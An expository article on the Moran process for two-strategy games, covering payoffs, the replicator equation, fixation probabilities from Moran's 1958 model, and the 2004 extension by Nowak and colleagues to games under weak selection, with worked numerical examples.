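# The Moran process for two-strategy games under weak selection

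## A game, a population of fixed size, and chance

The Moran process is a mathematical model of evolution in a population of fixed size. At each step, one individual produces a copy of itself and one individual, chosen at random, dies. An individual's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness, so fitter types tend to spread, but a less fit type sometimes takes over the whole population by chance. In the original model, which the statistician Patrick Moran published in 1958, each type had a constant fitness. In 2004 Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, let fitness depend on a game that the individuals play with one another, for example one between cooperators and defectors. A type's fitness then changes with the make-up of the population. The exact formulas are unwieldy but become simple under weak selection,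 where the game has only a small effect on fitness.

The Moran process is now well established in evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when success in a game means more offspring or more imitators. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), a paper on queueing systems, treats it as the canonical model for finite populations and the replicator equation as the canonical model for infinite ones.

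### The game and the average payoffs

Each individual in these models has a type that fixes its behaviour, so it does not reason about what to do. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish a biological interpretation, in which individuals inherit their strategies and successful types leave more offspring, from a cultural one, in which people copy those who are doing well. The mathematics is largely the same for both.

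There are two types, C and D, and four payoffs cover every possible meeting:

| | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|
| C receives | a | b |
| D receives | c | d |

The donation game is the simplest game of cooperation. A cooperator (C) gives up h to give its partner a larger benefit g, and a defector (D) does neither. So a = g − h, b = −h, c = g and d = 0. With g = 3 and h = 1, the payoffs are a = 2, b = −1, c = 3 and d = 0. Whatever its partner does, a player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. But two cooperators earn 2 each while two defectors earn nothing, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

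Now put N individuals together, i of them of type C, and let everyone meet everyone else once. Nobody meets itself, so a C meets i − 1 others of its own type and N − i of type D, while a D meets i of type C and N − i − 1 of its own type. Averaged over N − 1 meetings, the payoffs are

π_C(i) = [(i − 1)a + (N − i)b] / (N − 1)

π_D(i) = [ic + (N − i − 1)d] / (N − 1)

Subtracting the second from the first and collecting the terms in i gives the payoff difference

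Δπ(i) = ui + v,

where the slope u is (a − b − c + d)/(N − 1) and the constant v is [N(b − d) − (a − d)]/(N − 1).

The advantage of C over D is therefore a straight line in the number of C individuals. In the donation game the line is flat, because a − b − c + d = (g − h) + h − g + 0 = 0. What remains is v, and substituting the payoffs gives

Δπ = −h − g/(N − 1),

the same for every i. Both terms have a plain meaning. A cooperator pays h in every meeting and a defector never does. A defector also has one more cooperator among its partners than a cooperator has, since a cooperator cannot receive its own gift, and that extra partner is worth g/(N − 1) on average. With g = 3 and h = 1 the cooperator's deficit is 4 in a population of two, about 1.33 in a population of ten and about 1.03 in a population of a hundred. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional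 reward and punishment*, rely on the same constant gap when they study institutions that pay cooperators or fine defectors.

Excluding self-interaction can reverse which type earns more. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give the example a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3, d = 1. Here C earns more than D against either type of partner. But in a population of five C and five D, the average C earns 1.94 and the average D earns 2.11, because both types earn more against C and each D has one more C partner than each C has. In every population of 21 or fewer, D earns more on average at every value of i.

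### The infinite population

In an infinite population the missing self-encounter makes no difference, and the only thing to track is the share x of type C. The average payoffs become π_C = ax + b(1 − x) and π_D = cx + d(1 − x). The replicator equation, the field's standard deterministic model, sets the growth rate of each type's share equal to its payoff minus the population average. That average is xπ_C + (1 − x)π_D, so C exceeds it by (1 − x)(π_C − π_D), and the equation for two strategies is

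dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d].

Nothing moves when x = 0 or x = 1. There may also be a rest point in between, where the square bracket vanishes:

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

It lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when a > c and d > b, or when a < c and d < b. Apart from ties, there are therefore three kinds of outcome.

If one type earns more against both kinds of partner, it dominates, and its share grows towards 1 from any mixed starting point. In the donation game, defection dominates and the equation reduces to dx/dt = −hx(1 − x). With h = 1, a population that starts with 90% cooperators has fewer than 6% after five units of time.

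If a < c and b > d, each type does better than the other when it is rare, and the two coexist. The usual example is the Hawk–Dove game, in which hawks fight over a resource and doves do not. *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, by Ficici and Pollack, uses a = −25, b = 50, c = 0 and d = 15, with hawks as C. The rest point is x* = 7/12. The share of hawks falls when it is above x*, because hawks mostly meet other hawks, and rises when it is below x*, because they meet enough doves to exploit.

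If a > c and d > b, each type does better than the other when it is common enough, so the outcome depends on the starting proportions. Nowak and colleagues' example is a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for several rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, while the other strategy always defects. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds that makes a = 30, b = 9, c = 14 and d = 10, so x* = 1/17, or about 6%. This rest point is unstable, so tit-for-tat takes over if its share of the population starts above x* and dies out if it starts below. A single mutant in an infinite population always starts below x*, so the equation can't explain how tit-for-tat could get started.

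The two strategies can also tie, with a = c and b = d, in which case every mixture in an infinite population stays as it is. Traulsen and Hauert point out that this case is of limited interest there but becomes an important reference point in a finite population, where the mixture changes by chance alone.

### What a finite population adds

Under the replicator equation, the type with the higher payoff always gains, and the share of a type that is present can approach zero but never reach it. Neither is true in a population of ten. Suppose nine are cooperators and one is a defector. In the donation game with g = 3 and h = 1, the defector earns 3 and each cooperator about 1.67. But if each individual is equally likely to die next, the defector dies with probability 1/10. If a cooperator's offspring then takes its place, defection disappears despite its higher payoff, and only mutation, a copying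 error that changes an individual's type, can bring it back.

The *state* of the population is the number i of C individuals, so a population of ten has eleven possible states, 0 to 10. A *transition probability* is the chance of moving from one state to another in a single step. When one individual is born and one dies per step, i can only rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, and the probabilities of these three outcomes add up to one. They depend only on the present state, not on how the population reached it. An *absorbing state* is one that the population cannot leave. Without mutation, the two absorbing states are i = 0 and i = N, where N is the population size, because a population of one type can only produce more of that type.

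If every individual has some chance to reproduce, the population eventually reaches one of these two states. From any mixed state there is a positive probability, perhaps tiny, that C replaces D at every step until no D remains, which takes at most N − 1 steps. Let ε be the smallest of these probabilities over all mixed states. After k stretches of N − 1 steps, the chance that both types are still present is at most (1 − ε)^k, which goes to zero as k grows. This argument does not use the payoffs, so it applies even to the Hawk–Dove game, where the two types coexist forever under the replicator equation. In that game, though, the wait can be extremely long, and a population may spend nearly all of it close to x*.

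So in a finite population we can ask how likely each type is to replace the other and how long that takes. The replicator equation gives neither the probability nor the time, although the finite model approaches the equation as N grows.

### Small populations before 2004

Biologists had noticed some of this well before 2004. In the 1970s, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a small share of mutants cannot invade once everyone plays it. In the notation used here, D is evolutionarily stable if d > b, or if d = b and c > a. The definition assumes an infinite population. Riley in 1979 and Vickery in 1987 showed that mutants can invade a finite population even if its strategy meets these conditions, as Neill (2004) describes in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*.

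The cause is again the missing self-encounter. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, redefined evolutionary stability to account for it and found that a stable strategy in a finite population is "spiteful", meaning that the player acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own, and more so the smaller the population. Selection depends on relative payoff, so in a population of two, harming the other individual is as good as helping oneself. In Schaffer's version of the Hawk–Dove game the effect fades as N grows, which encouraged others to ignore it in large populations, but this isn't always safe. In Neill's counterexample, b = d = 2, c = 0 and a = −1. D passes the infinite-population test, but the formula above gives Δπ(i) = (3 − i)/(N − 1), so one or two C mutants do better than the residents however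 large N is.

Schaffer and Neill both used deterministic dynamics, in which the type with the higher average payoff grows. Fogel and colleagues (1998) added chance through simulation in *On the Instability of Evolutionary Stable Strategies in Small Populations*. They varied the strength of selection and the amount of mixing, and concluded that evolutionarily stable strategies may be a poor explanation of how small populations behave, even when selection is fairly weak and mixing is persistent. In related Hawk–Dove experiments by the same group, populations that started at exactly 7/12 hawks moved away from that proportion.

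Ficici and Pollack replied in 2000 that much of the trouble came from how the simulations chose parents. One earlier series had replaced the worse half of the population with copies of the better half. When the share of hawks is between 1/2 and 7/12, hawks have the higher payoff and fill the whole better half, so the next generation consists entirely of hawks. This would also happen in an infinite population, so it is not evidence about the effect of finite size.

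For their own test they used a gentler rule that fills each place in the next generation by a separate random draw weighted by fitness. They let individuals play against themselves, which is unnatural for animals but removes Schaffer's effect and isolates the effect of chance. Populations of 60 to 900 started at 7/12 hawks and ran for 2,000 generations, with 100 runs for each size. The average share of hawks was 0.5782 in populations of 60 and 0.5830 in populations of 900, compared with the theoretical 0.5833. The shortfall was statistically significant at every size. They explained that a population that falls below 7/12 takes longer to return than one that rises equally far above it, so populations spend more time below 7/12.

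In a population of 60 that shortfall is about a third of one hawk. Excluding self-play has the opposite effect, raising the point at which hawks and doves have equal payoffs to two thirds of a hawk above 7/12 of the population. The replicator equation therefore predicted the long-run average in this game very well, and Fogel and colleagues' doubts look overstated. It was much worse at predicting any single population, since individual runs with a population of 60 swung widely around the average. Ficici and Pollack also showed that a different sampling method, which allots offspring almost exactly in proportion to fitness, keeps even a population of 61 close to the rest point. But that method removes nearly all the chance, so it is weak evidence about populations where births and deaths are random.

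Both sides were mainly arguing about which mix of strategies a population stays near, and about one game in which it does stay near a mix. Ficici and Pollack did note that the population inevitably ends up all hawks or all doves, and their numerical method, which repeatedly multiplied a matrix of transition probabilities by itself, could in principle give the probability of each outcome. It remained unclear for much longer when infinite-population models accurately describe large finite populations, and Molina and Earn (2021) were still working on this question for games with many players in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations*. Taylor and colleagues observed in 2004 that most analytic results for finite populations concerned dynamics in which players switch to the best reply to what others are doing. For reproduction in proportion to payoff, there were simulations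 and definitions of stability but hardly any formulas.

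## 1958 to 1975: Moran's model with constant reproduction rates

Population geneticists had exact formulas only for constant fitness. These formulas grew out of Moran's 1958 paper, *Random processes in genetics*. Their derivation also works when fitness depends on a game, so Nowak and colleagues could build on it in 2004.

The standard model before Moran's was the Wright–Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. All N individuals die at once and N newcomers replace them. Each newcomer copies a randomly chosen member of the old generation. If i members of the old generation were of type C, each newcomer is independently C with probability i/N. The population can therefore jump from any mixed state to any other in a single generation. Traulsen and Hauert point out that one individual could in principle be the parent of the entire next generation.

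In Moran's model, births and deaths instead occur one at a time, so generations overlap. Geneticists usually count N births and N deaths as one generation. In a population of 100, a given individual is still alive after 100 deaths with probability (1 − 1/100)^100, or about 37%. *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* notes that some individuals born during that time may not have survived for long.

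This change makes exact answers possible for any N, because the number of C individuals in Moran's model changes by at most one per step. The Wright–Fisher model has no exact formula for the probability that a type with an advantage takes over. Moran (1960), in *The survival of a mutant gene under selection. II*, discussed an approximation of Fisher's that holds only while N times the square of the advantage is small. In 1963, Ewens had to invert a matrix numerically to compare the two models in *The mean time for absorption in a process of genetic type*, and he chose a population of twelve because that was about the largest he could readily handle.

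### One birth and one death

Let f_C and f_D be the fitnesses of the two types. A time step has three parts:

1. One individual becomes the parent. Each individual's chance is proportional to its fitness.
2. One individual dies. Each of the N individuals has the same chance, 1/N.
3. A copy of the parent takes the dead individual's place.

The i individuals of type C together carry a weight of i·f_C out of a total of i·f_C + (N − i)f_D. The number of C rises by one if the parent is C and the individual that dies is D. It falls by one in the opposite case. Writing T⁺(i) and T⁻(i) for the two probabilities,

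T⁺(i) = [i·f_C / (i·f_C + (N − i)f_D)] × (N − i)/N

T⁻(i) = [(N − i)f_D / (i·f_C + (N − i)f_D)] × i/N.

With the remaining probability, 1 − T⁺(i) − T⁻(i), the parent and the dead individual are of the same type and the number of C stays the same. For example, in a population of ten with four C, f_C = 1.5 and f_D = 1, the four C and the six D each have a total weight of 6, so the parent is C with probability 1/2. The number of C rises with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and falls with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

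The ratio γ(i) = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i) is much simpler than either probability. Both contain the product i(N − i), the factor 1/N and the total fitness, and all of these cancel, as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) shows for constant fitness. What remains is

γ(i) = f_D / f_C.

In the example it is 0.2/0.3 = 2/3, which is 1/1.5.

The parent itself may be the one to die, in which case its own copy replaces it. A modeller could rule this out by drawing the death from the N − 1 other individuals. If the parent is C, a D then dies with probability (N − i)/(N − 1) instead of (N − i)/N. If the parent is D, a C dies with probability i/(N − 1) instead of i/N. T⁺ and T⁻ both grow by a factor of N/(N − 1), so γ and each type's chance of taking over stay the same. The numbers of C and D change more often, by about 11% in a population of ten.

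### Equal fitness

If the two types are equally fit, T⁺(i) and T⁻(i) are both i(N − i)/N². The expected number of C after one step is i + T⁺(i) − T⁻(i) = i. The same holds at every later step, so the expected number of C never changes.

This is enough to find the fixation probability. The population eventually becomes all C or all D, as the argument in the previous section showed. Let φ(i) be the probability that it ends as all C after starting with i. The expected number of C at the end is N × φ(i) + 0 × (1 − φ(i)), and it must equal the number at the start, so

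φ(i) = i/N.

If 10,000 separate populations of 100 each start with 30 C individuals, about 3,000 end as all C and about 7,000 as all D. The share of C across all the populations stays close to 30% throughout, even though each population eventually loses one of its types.

Ewens (2006), in *Mathematical Population Genetics*, gives a more informal argument that he considers more useful to geneticists. After a long enough time, everyone alive descends from a single member of the original population. Under equal fitness, each of the N original members has the same chance of being that ancestor, so if i of them are C, then C takes over with probability i/N. A single neutral mutant therefore takes over with probability 1/N. The argument does not use the rule for births and deaths, and the probability is the same in the Wright–Fisher model.

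Suppose each birth produces a neutral mutant with a small probability u. A generation of N births then produces Nu mutants on average. Each takes over with probability 1/N, so neutral mutations spread through the whole population at the rate Nu × 1/N = u per generation, whatever the population size. Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, credits this result to the geneticist Motoo Kimura and explains how it serves as a "molecular clock", which uses the number of genetic differences between two species to estimate when they separated. *Modeling evolution using the probability of fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) dates to 1969 the first models that multiply a rate of new mutants by a fixation probability, although such probabilities had been available since the 1920s.

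### The general formula

When the types differ in fitness, the expected number of C does change, and finding φ(i) takes more work. The method is to relate φ(i) to its neighbours by asking what the next step can do. From state i the population moves to i − 1, stays where it is or moves to i + 1, and then takes over from there with the matching probability. So for every i from 1 to N − 1,

φ(i) = T⁻(i)φ(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)]φ(i) + T⁺(i)φ(i + 1),

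with φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1 at the ends. Subtracting φ(i) from both sides and collecting terms gives

T⁺(i)[φ(i + 1) − φ(i)] = T⁻(i)[φ(i) − φ(i − 1)].

Only differences between neighbouring values now appear. Write y(i) = φ(i) − φ(i − 1) for the amount by which the i-th C individual improves the chance of taking over. Dividing by T⁺(i) turns the equation into

y(i + 1) = γ(i)y(i).

Each difference is the previous one times γ. The first is y(1) = φ(1) − φ(0) = φ(1), which is the fixation probability ρ of a single C. Multiplying step by step,

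y(2) = γ(1)ρ,  y(3) = γ(1)γ(2)ρ,  and in general y(k + 1) = γ(1)γ(2)…γ(k)ρ.

The value of ρ is still unknown, and the condition φ(N) = 1 supplies it. Adding up all the differences from y(1) to y(N), every intermediate φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to φ(N) − φ(0) = 1. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Hence

1 = ρ[1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1)],

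or, in compact form,

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} Π_{j=1}^{k} γ(j)).

Stopping the sum of differences at y(i) gives the chance of taking over from i individuals:

φ(i) = ρ(1 + Σ_{k=1}^{i−1} Π_{j=1}^{k} γ(j)).

For example, in a population of three with γ = 2/3 in both mixed states, ρ = 1/(1 + 2/3 + 4/9) = 9/19, or about 0.47, and φ(2) = 9/19 × (1 + 2/3) = 15/19, or about 0.79. If γ is 1 everywhere, all N terms in the bracket equal 1, so ρ is again 1/N.

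The opposite takeover comes almost for free. A single D among N − 1 C succeeds exactly when C fails from state N − 1, which has probability 1 − φ(N − 1) = y(N). Writing ρ_C and ρ_D for the fixation probabilities of a single C and a single D,

ρ_D / ρ_C = γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1).

In the population of three this is 4/9, so ρ_D is 4/19.

The derivation requires only that i change by at most one per step. In the Wright–Fisher model, the equation for φ(i) involves every other value of φ, so the difference between two neighboring values no longer determines the next difference. In Moran's model γ(i) may take a different value in each state, which makes the formula useful for games. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, still start from this formula and note that it depends only on the relative fitness of the types in the mixed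 states. The ratio γ(1) appears in all N − 1 products and γ(N − 1) in only one, so a mutant's fate depends most on how well it does while it is rare.

### A constant advantage

Now let C have relative fitness r, meaning that f_C is r times f_D in every state. Then γ(i) = 1/r throughout, and the bracket in the formula becomes the geometric series 1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1). Summing it gives

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^(−N)),

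and from i individuals φ(i) = (1 − r^(−i)) / (1 − r^(−N)). For r = 1 the fraction is 0/0, but the series still gives 1/N. Ewens credits the result to Moran's 1958 paper, while McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013), in *Formal properties of the probability of fixation*, credit a paper that Moran published in 1959.

A short derivation like the one for equal fitness also works here. The expected number of C now increases if r > 1, but the expected value of r^(−i) stays constant. A step up multiplies this quantity by 1/r and a step down multiplies it by r, but steps up are r times as frequent, so the two effects cancel. When the process ends, the quantity is r^(−N) if C has taken over and 1 if it has died out. Therefore r^(−N)φ(i) + 1 − φ(i) = r^(−i), which rearranges to the formula above.

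For N = 100 and r = 1.01, the numerator is 0.0099 and the denominator 0.630, so ρ is about 0.0157. A neutral mutant has 0.01. An advantage of 1% thus improves the mutant's chance by more than half, and still leaves it with a failure rate above 98%. Nowak works out a range of cases for the same population size, together with the number of times a mutant must appear before one of its lines has an even chance of having taken over:

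| Relative fitness r | Fixation probability ρ | Appearances for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 1.01 | 0.016 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 0.0058 | 119 |
| 0.9 | 0.000003 | about 235,000 |

The last column gives the number of times a good mutation must arise before its success is reasonably sure. According to McCandlish and Stoltzfus, this is what geneticists of the 1920s and 1930s usually used such formulas to find.

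Disadvantageous mutants can take over, but the chance is much smaller in large populations. With r = 0.99, it is 0.0058 in a population of 100 and less than one in two million in a population of 1,000. The ratio of the takeover probabilities in the two directions, ρ_C/ρ_D, is r^(N−1), so it is also sensitive to population size. For N = 100, the ratio is about 2.7 when r = 1.01 and about 12,500 when r = 1.1.

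With constant fitness, the different criteria for whether selection favours C agree. If r > 1, every term of the series after the first is below 1, so ρ_C exceeds 1/N, and the ratio above shows that ρ_C also exceeds ρ_D. Both inequalities hold for every N ≥ 2 and reverse if r < 1. In a game the criteria can disagree, because a type may do badly when rare and well when common.

### Why most advantageous mutants die out

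Apart from steps that leave the population unchanged, the number of C individuals in Moran's model with constant fitness follows a random walk. At each change, it rises by one with probability r/(1 + r) and falls by one with probability 1/(1 + r). For r = 1.01, these probabilities are 50.25% and 49.75%. A new mutant starts as a single copy, so the first change eliminates it in almost half of all cases.

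Replacing N in the formula with a smaller number gives the probability that the mutant reaches that many copies. In a population of 100, a mutant with r = 1.01 reaches ten copies with probability 0.1045, compared with 0.1 for a neutral mutant. From ten copies, it takes over the population with probability 0.150, again compared with 0.1 for a neutral mutant. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes after the mutant reaches ten copies, by which point about nine in ten mutants have died out.

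A larger population does not rescue these mutants. In a very large one, a rare C type grows or shrinks without its copies getting in one another's way. Let E be the probability that the line of a single C eventually dies out. The first change either kills it, with probability 1/(1 + r), or produces a second copy, and then both lines must die out independently, which has probability E². So

E = 1/(1 + r) + [r/(1 + r)]E²,

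whose solutions are E = 1 and E = 1/r. For r > 1 the second is the right one, and the mutant survives with probability 1 − 1/r. This is also the limit of the exact formula as N grows. A mutant that reproduces at twice the rate of everyone else fails half the time, even in an unlimited population. The replicator equation shows an advantageous type always winning because it starts from a positive share of an infinite population, which is already infinitely many individuals, and so it skips the stage at which mutants usually die out.

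For a small advantage s = r − 1, the limit 1 − 1/r is close to s. This is one of two simple approximations. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, show that the order of the limits decides between them. Letting s shrink first and then N grow gives 1/N + s/2. Letting N grow first and then s shrink gives s. With r = 1.01 they compare as follows:

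| N | Exact ρ | 1/N + s/2 | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1045 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0157 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The effect of selection depends on the product Ns. If Ns is well below 1, chance dominates and the mutant is only slightly more likely to fix than a neutral one. If it is well above 1, the mutant's fate depends on surviving its first few steps, and population size hardly matters. An approximation that goes back to Fisher and Wright covers both cases and gives ρ as about Ns/(1 − e^(−Ns)) times the neutral value. For Ns = 1 this factor is 1.58, whether the advantage is 1% in a population of 100 or 0.1% in a population of 1,000.

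### Twice the chance with separate generations

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated in 1927 that a mutant with a small advantage s survives with probability 2s, and Kimura (1962) recovered this value from a more general approximation. In Moran's model, the probability is s. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) connects the two results through a model in which a fixed share of the population is renewed at each step, and shows that the fixation probability rises steadily from s to 2s as that share increases.

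The reason is that the number of offspring varies more in Moran's model. In a large Wright–Fisher population with equal fitness, about 37% of individuals leave no offspring, and the variance of the number of offspring is about 1. In Moran's model, an individual's next event is equally likely to be a birth or its own death, so half of all individuals leave no offspring, a quarter leave one, an eighth leave two, and so on. The average is again 1, but the variance is 2. With this larger variance, more advantageous mutants are lost early by chance.

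The same variance makes neutral drift faster. Moran found in 1958 that genetic variety disappears twice as fast in his model as in Wright's. In Ewens's population of twelve, with six of each type and equal fitness, one type takes over after an average of 94 births and deaths in Moran's model and 184 in Wright's. Overlapping generations alone probably don't cause this difference. In 1975 Charlesworth and Williamson found that a gene of small effect in a large, randomly mating population with overlapping generations has a survival probability similar to the usual one for separate generations.

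## 2004: the game enters the reproduction rate

Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki, Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg put a game into Moran's model in two 2004 papers. They kept his births and deaths but made each type's fitness depend on its average payoff. Fitness that depends on the make-up of the population was not entirely new. Taylor and colleagues cite geneticists who, from 1981 on, studied fixation under balancing selection, which keeps several gene variants in a population. The new step was to derive exact results for an arbitrary two-strategy game.

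### Background fitness and the weight of the game

Nowak and colleagues define the fitness of the two types as

f_C(i) = 1 − w + wπ_C(i)

f_D(i) = 1 − w + wπ_D(i),

with w between 0 and 1. The 1 is the background fitness, the part of reproductive success that has nothing to do with the game and is the same for everyone. It gets the weight 1 − w and the payoff gets the weight w. At w = 0 the game has no influence, and the process is neutral drift. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff.

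Taylor and colleagues' model is the case w = 1, and they don't write w. They also add up an individual's payoffs over all its meetings instead of averaging them. This multiplies every fitness by N − 1 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because reproduction depends only on relative fitness.

*Replicator equations induced by microscopic processes in nonoverlapping population playing bimatrix games* (2021) interprets w as the probability that fitness comes from the game rather than the baseline. But w alone does not determine how much the game matters, because that also depends on the size of the payoffs. With w = 0.1, a population of defectors in the ten-round tit-for-tat game earns 10 each, so their fitness is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, and more than half of it comes from the game. In the donation game, defectors earn nothing from each other, so their fitness is 0.9, all of it from the baseline.

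In the replicator equation, the difference between the two fitnesses is wΔπ, so w multiplies the speed at which the shares change but doesn't affect the direction of change or the rest points. In a finite population, w also sets how strongly payoffs affect the outcome relative to chance, and every fixation probability in a game depends on it.

### The other common form, and the cap on w

Many papers write fitness as 1 + wπ instead. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, do so, for example. The two forms describe the same model with a different scale for w, since

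1 − w + wπ = (1 − w)[1 + (w/(1 − w))π].

A process with fitness 1 − w + wπ is identical to one with fitness 1 + w′π, where w′ = w/(1 − w), because the factor 1 − w is common to all individuals and cancels when they compete to reproduce. A value of w = 0.1 in the first form corresponds to 0.111 in the second, and 0.01 to 0.0101, so the difference is negligible for weak selection. It matters for strong selection, where w = 1/2 corresponds to w′ = 1, and w = 1 would need an infinite w′. Values of w from papers that use different forms are not directly comparable.

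Fitness is a weight in a random draw, so it can't be negative. If the lowest possible average payoff is −m, fitness 1 − w + wπ stays positive only for w < 1/(1 + m), and fitness 1 + wπ only for w < 1/m. In the donation game with h = 1, a lone cooperator has the lowest payoff, −1. The limits are then 1/2 and 1, which are equivalent because the two forms scale w differently. As w approaches the limit, the lone cooperator's fitness goes to zero, and so does its chance of taking over.

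Authors avoid negative fitness in different ways. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, choose the selection intensity so that every fitness is positive. Almi, Durastanti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling limits for Moran processes on metric strategy spaces*, assume non-negative payoffs when w does not shrink towards zero. Others make fitness an exponential function of payoff, which is always positive.

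Adding a constant to every payoff would also remove negative values, but this alters the process. If k is the constant, then

1 + w(π + k) = (1 + wk)[1 + (w/(1 + wk))π],

so a positive k reduces the selection intensity from w to w/(1 + wk). Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, point out this effect and consider it harmless in the limit of weak selection, where w is already tiny. The replicator equation is unaffected by such a constant for any k, because it contains only payoff differences.

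### The transition probabilities

A time step has the same three parts as in 1958. Let F(i) = i·f_C(i) + (N − i)f_D(i) be the total fitness of the population. Then

T⁺(i) = [i·f_C(i) / F(i)] × (N − i)/N

T⁻(i) = [(N − i)f_D(i) / F(i)] × i/N.

Dividing the second by the first,

γ(i) = [(N − i)f_D(i) × i] / [i·f_C(i) × (N − i)] = f_D(i)/f_C(i).

Everything else cancels, as it did for constant fitness, but f_C and f_D now depend on i. Written out,

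γ(i) = [1 − w + wπ_D(i)] / [1 − w + wπ_C(i)].

This ratio is above 1 exactly when D earns more than C in state i, and the general formula for ρ applies to it unchanged. The total fitness F(i) affects how often the state changes, and so how long the process takes, but not which type wins.

Setting a = b = r, c = d = 1 and w = 1 gives the constant advantage r, so the older model is a special case. Computer scientists have extended Moran's model differently and also call the result a "generalized Moran process". In *Approximating Fixation Probabilities in the Generalized Moran Process* (2011), individuals occupy the points of a network, and the mutant has a constant fitness r that does not depend on a game. If every point is connected to every other, this is the original model.

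### Three individuals, worked by hand

The smallest population with more than one mixed state has three individuals. Take the donation game with g = 3 and h = 1, so that a = 2, b = −1, c = 3 and d = 0, and let w = 0.1.

With one cooperator, the cooperator meets two defectors and earns −1 on average. Each defector meets one cooperator and one defector and earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. With two cooperators, each cooperator meets one of each type and earns (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and the defector meets two cooperators and earns 3. Fitness is 0.9 plus a tenth of the payoff:

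| | one cooperator (i = 1) | two cooperators (i = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| π_C | −1 | 0.5 |
| π_D | 1.5 | 3 |
| f_C | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| f_D | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| γ | 1.3125 | 1.263 |

As a check on the cancellation, the total fitness at i = 1 is 0.8 + 2 × 1.05 = 2.9. The cooperator reproduces and a defector dies with probability (0.8/2.9) × (2/3) = 0.184. A defector reproduces and the cooperator dies with probability (2.1/2.9) × (1/3) = 0.241. The ratio of the second probability to the first is again 1.3125.

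The fixation probability of the single cooperator is

ρ = 1/(1 + 1.3125 + 1.3125 × 1.263) = 1/3.970 = 0.252,

compared with 1/3 for a neutral mutant. A single defector among two cooperators takes over with probability 0.252 × 1.658 = 0.418. Selection works against cooperation, as it should in this game, but a cooperator still succeeds in one case out of four.

The cooperator's chance depends strongly on the intensity of selection, w. It is 0.325 at w = 0.01, which is close to neutral, and 0.049 at w = 0.4.

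The payoff gap is Δπ = −h − g/(N − 1) = −2.5 for every i. γ(1) and γ(2) still differ because everyone earns more when there are two cooperators, which makes the same gap a smaller fraction of fitness. For the same reason, adding 10 to every payoff in the table raises ρ from 0.252 to 0.292, although the gap stays at −2.5. The exact result therefore depends on the level of payoffs as well as their differences. This dependence has almost disappeared at w = 0.01, where γ(1) = 1.0255 and γ(2) = 1.0251, and a first-order expansion in w removes it entirely.

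### Invasion and replacement

In a game, a type can be less fit when rare and still be more likely than a neutral type to take over. Taylor and colleagues say selection favours C *invading* D if a single C has a higher fitness than the D individuals around it (Δπ(1) > 0), and favours C *replacing* D if the fixation probability of that single C exceeds 1/N. The two conditions can differ because the fixation probability depends on fitness in every state from 1 to N − 1, not just the first.

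In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, selection can oppose a strategy's invasion and still favor its replacement of the other strategy. Suppose tit-for-tat plays against unconditional defection for ten rounds, with a = 30, b = 9, c = 14 and d = 10, in a population of ten. A lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 and each defector about 10.4, so selection opposes invasion. Two tit-for-tat players already earn 11.3 each against the defectors' 10.9, and their lead grows as their number rises. With w = 0.1, the ratios γ(1) to γ(9) fall from 1.08 to 0.63, and only γ(1) is above 1. The formula gives tit-for-tat a fixation probability of ρ = 0.152, about one and a half times the neutral value of 0.1. A single defector among nine tit-for-tat players takes over with probability 0.019.

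A single tit-for-tat player can therefore spread among defectors, which the replicator equation rules out. In a population of ten, it has to survive only one unfavourable state, and it sometimes gets past it by chance. It still fails about 85% of the time, so it would typically take several such mutants before one succeeded.

Nowak and colleagues plotted Nρ, the fixation probability relative to the neutral one, against N for this game. The curve has a single hump and lies above 1 only for intermediate N. In very small populations, a tit-for-tat player that helps a defector in the first round gives a large relative advantage to one of its few competitors. With w = 0.1, its fixation probability is 0.439 in a population of two and 0.322 in a population of three, both below neutral, and it first exceeds 1/N in a population of four. In very large populations, tit-for-tat starts out rare and has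 to get through many unfavourable states before it is common enough for selection to favour it.

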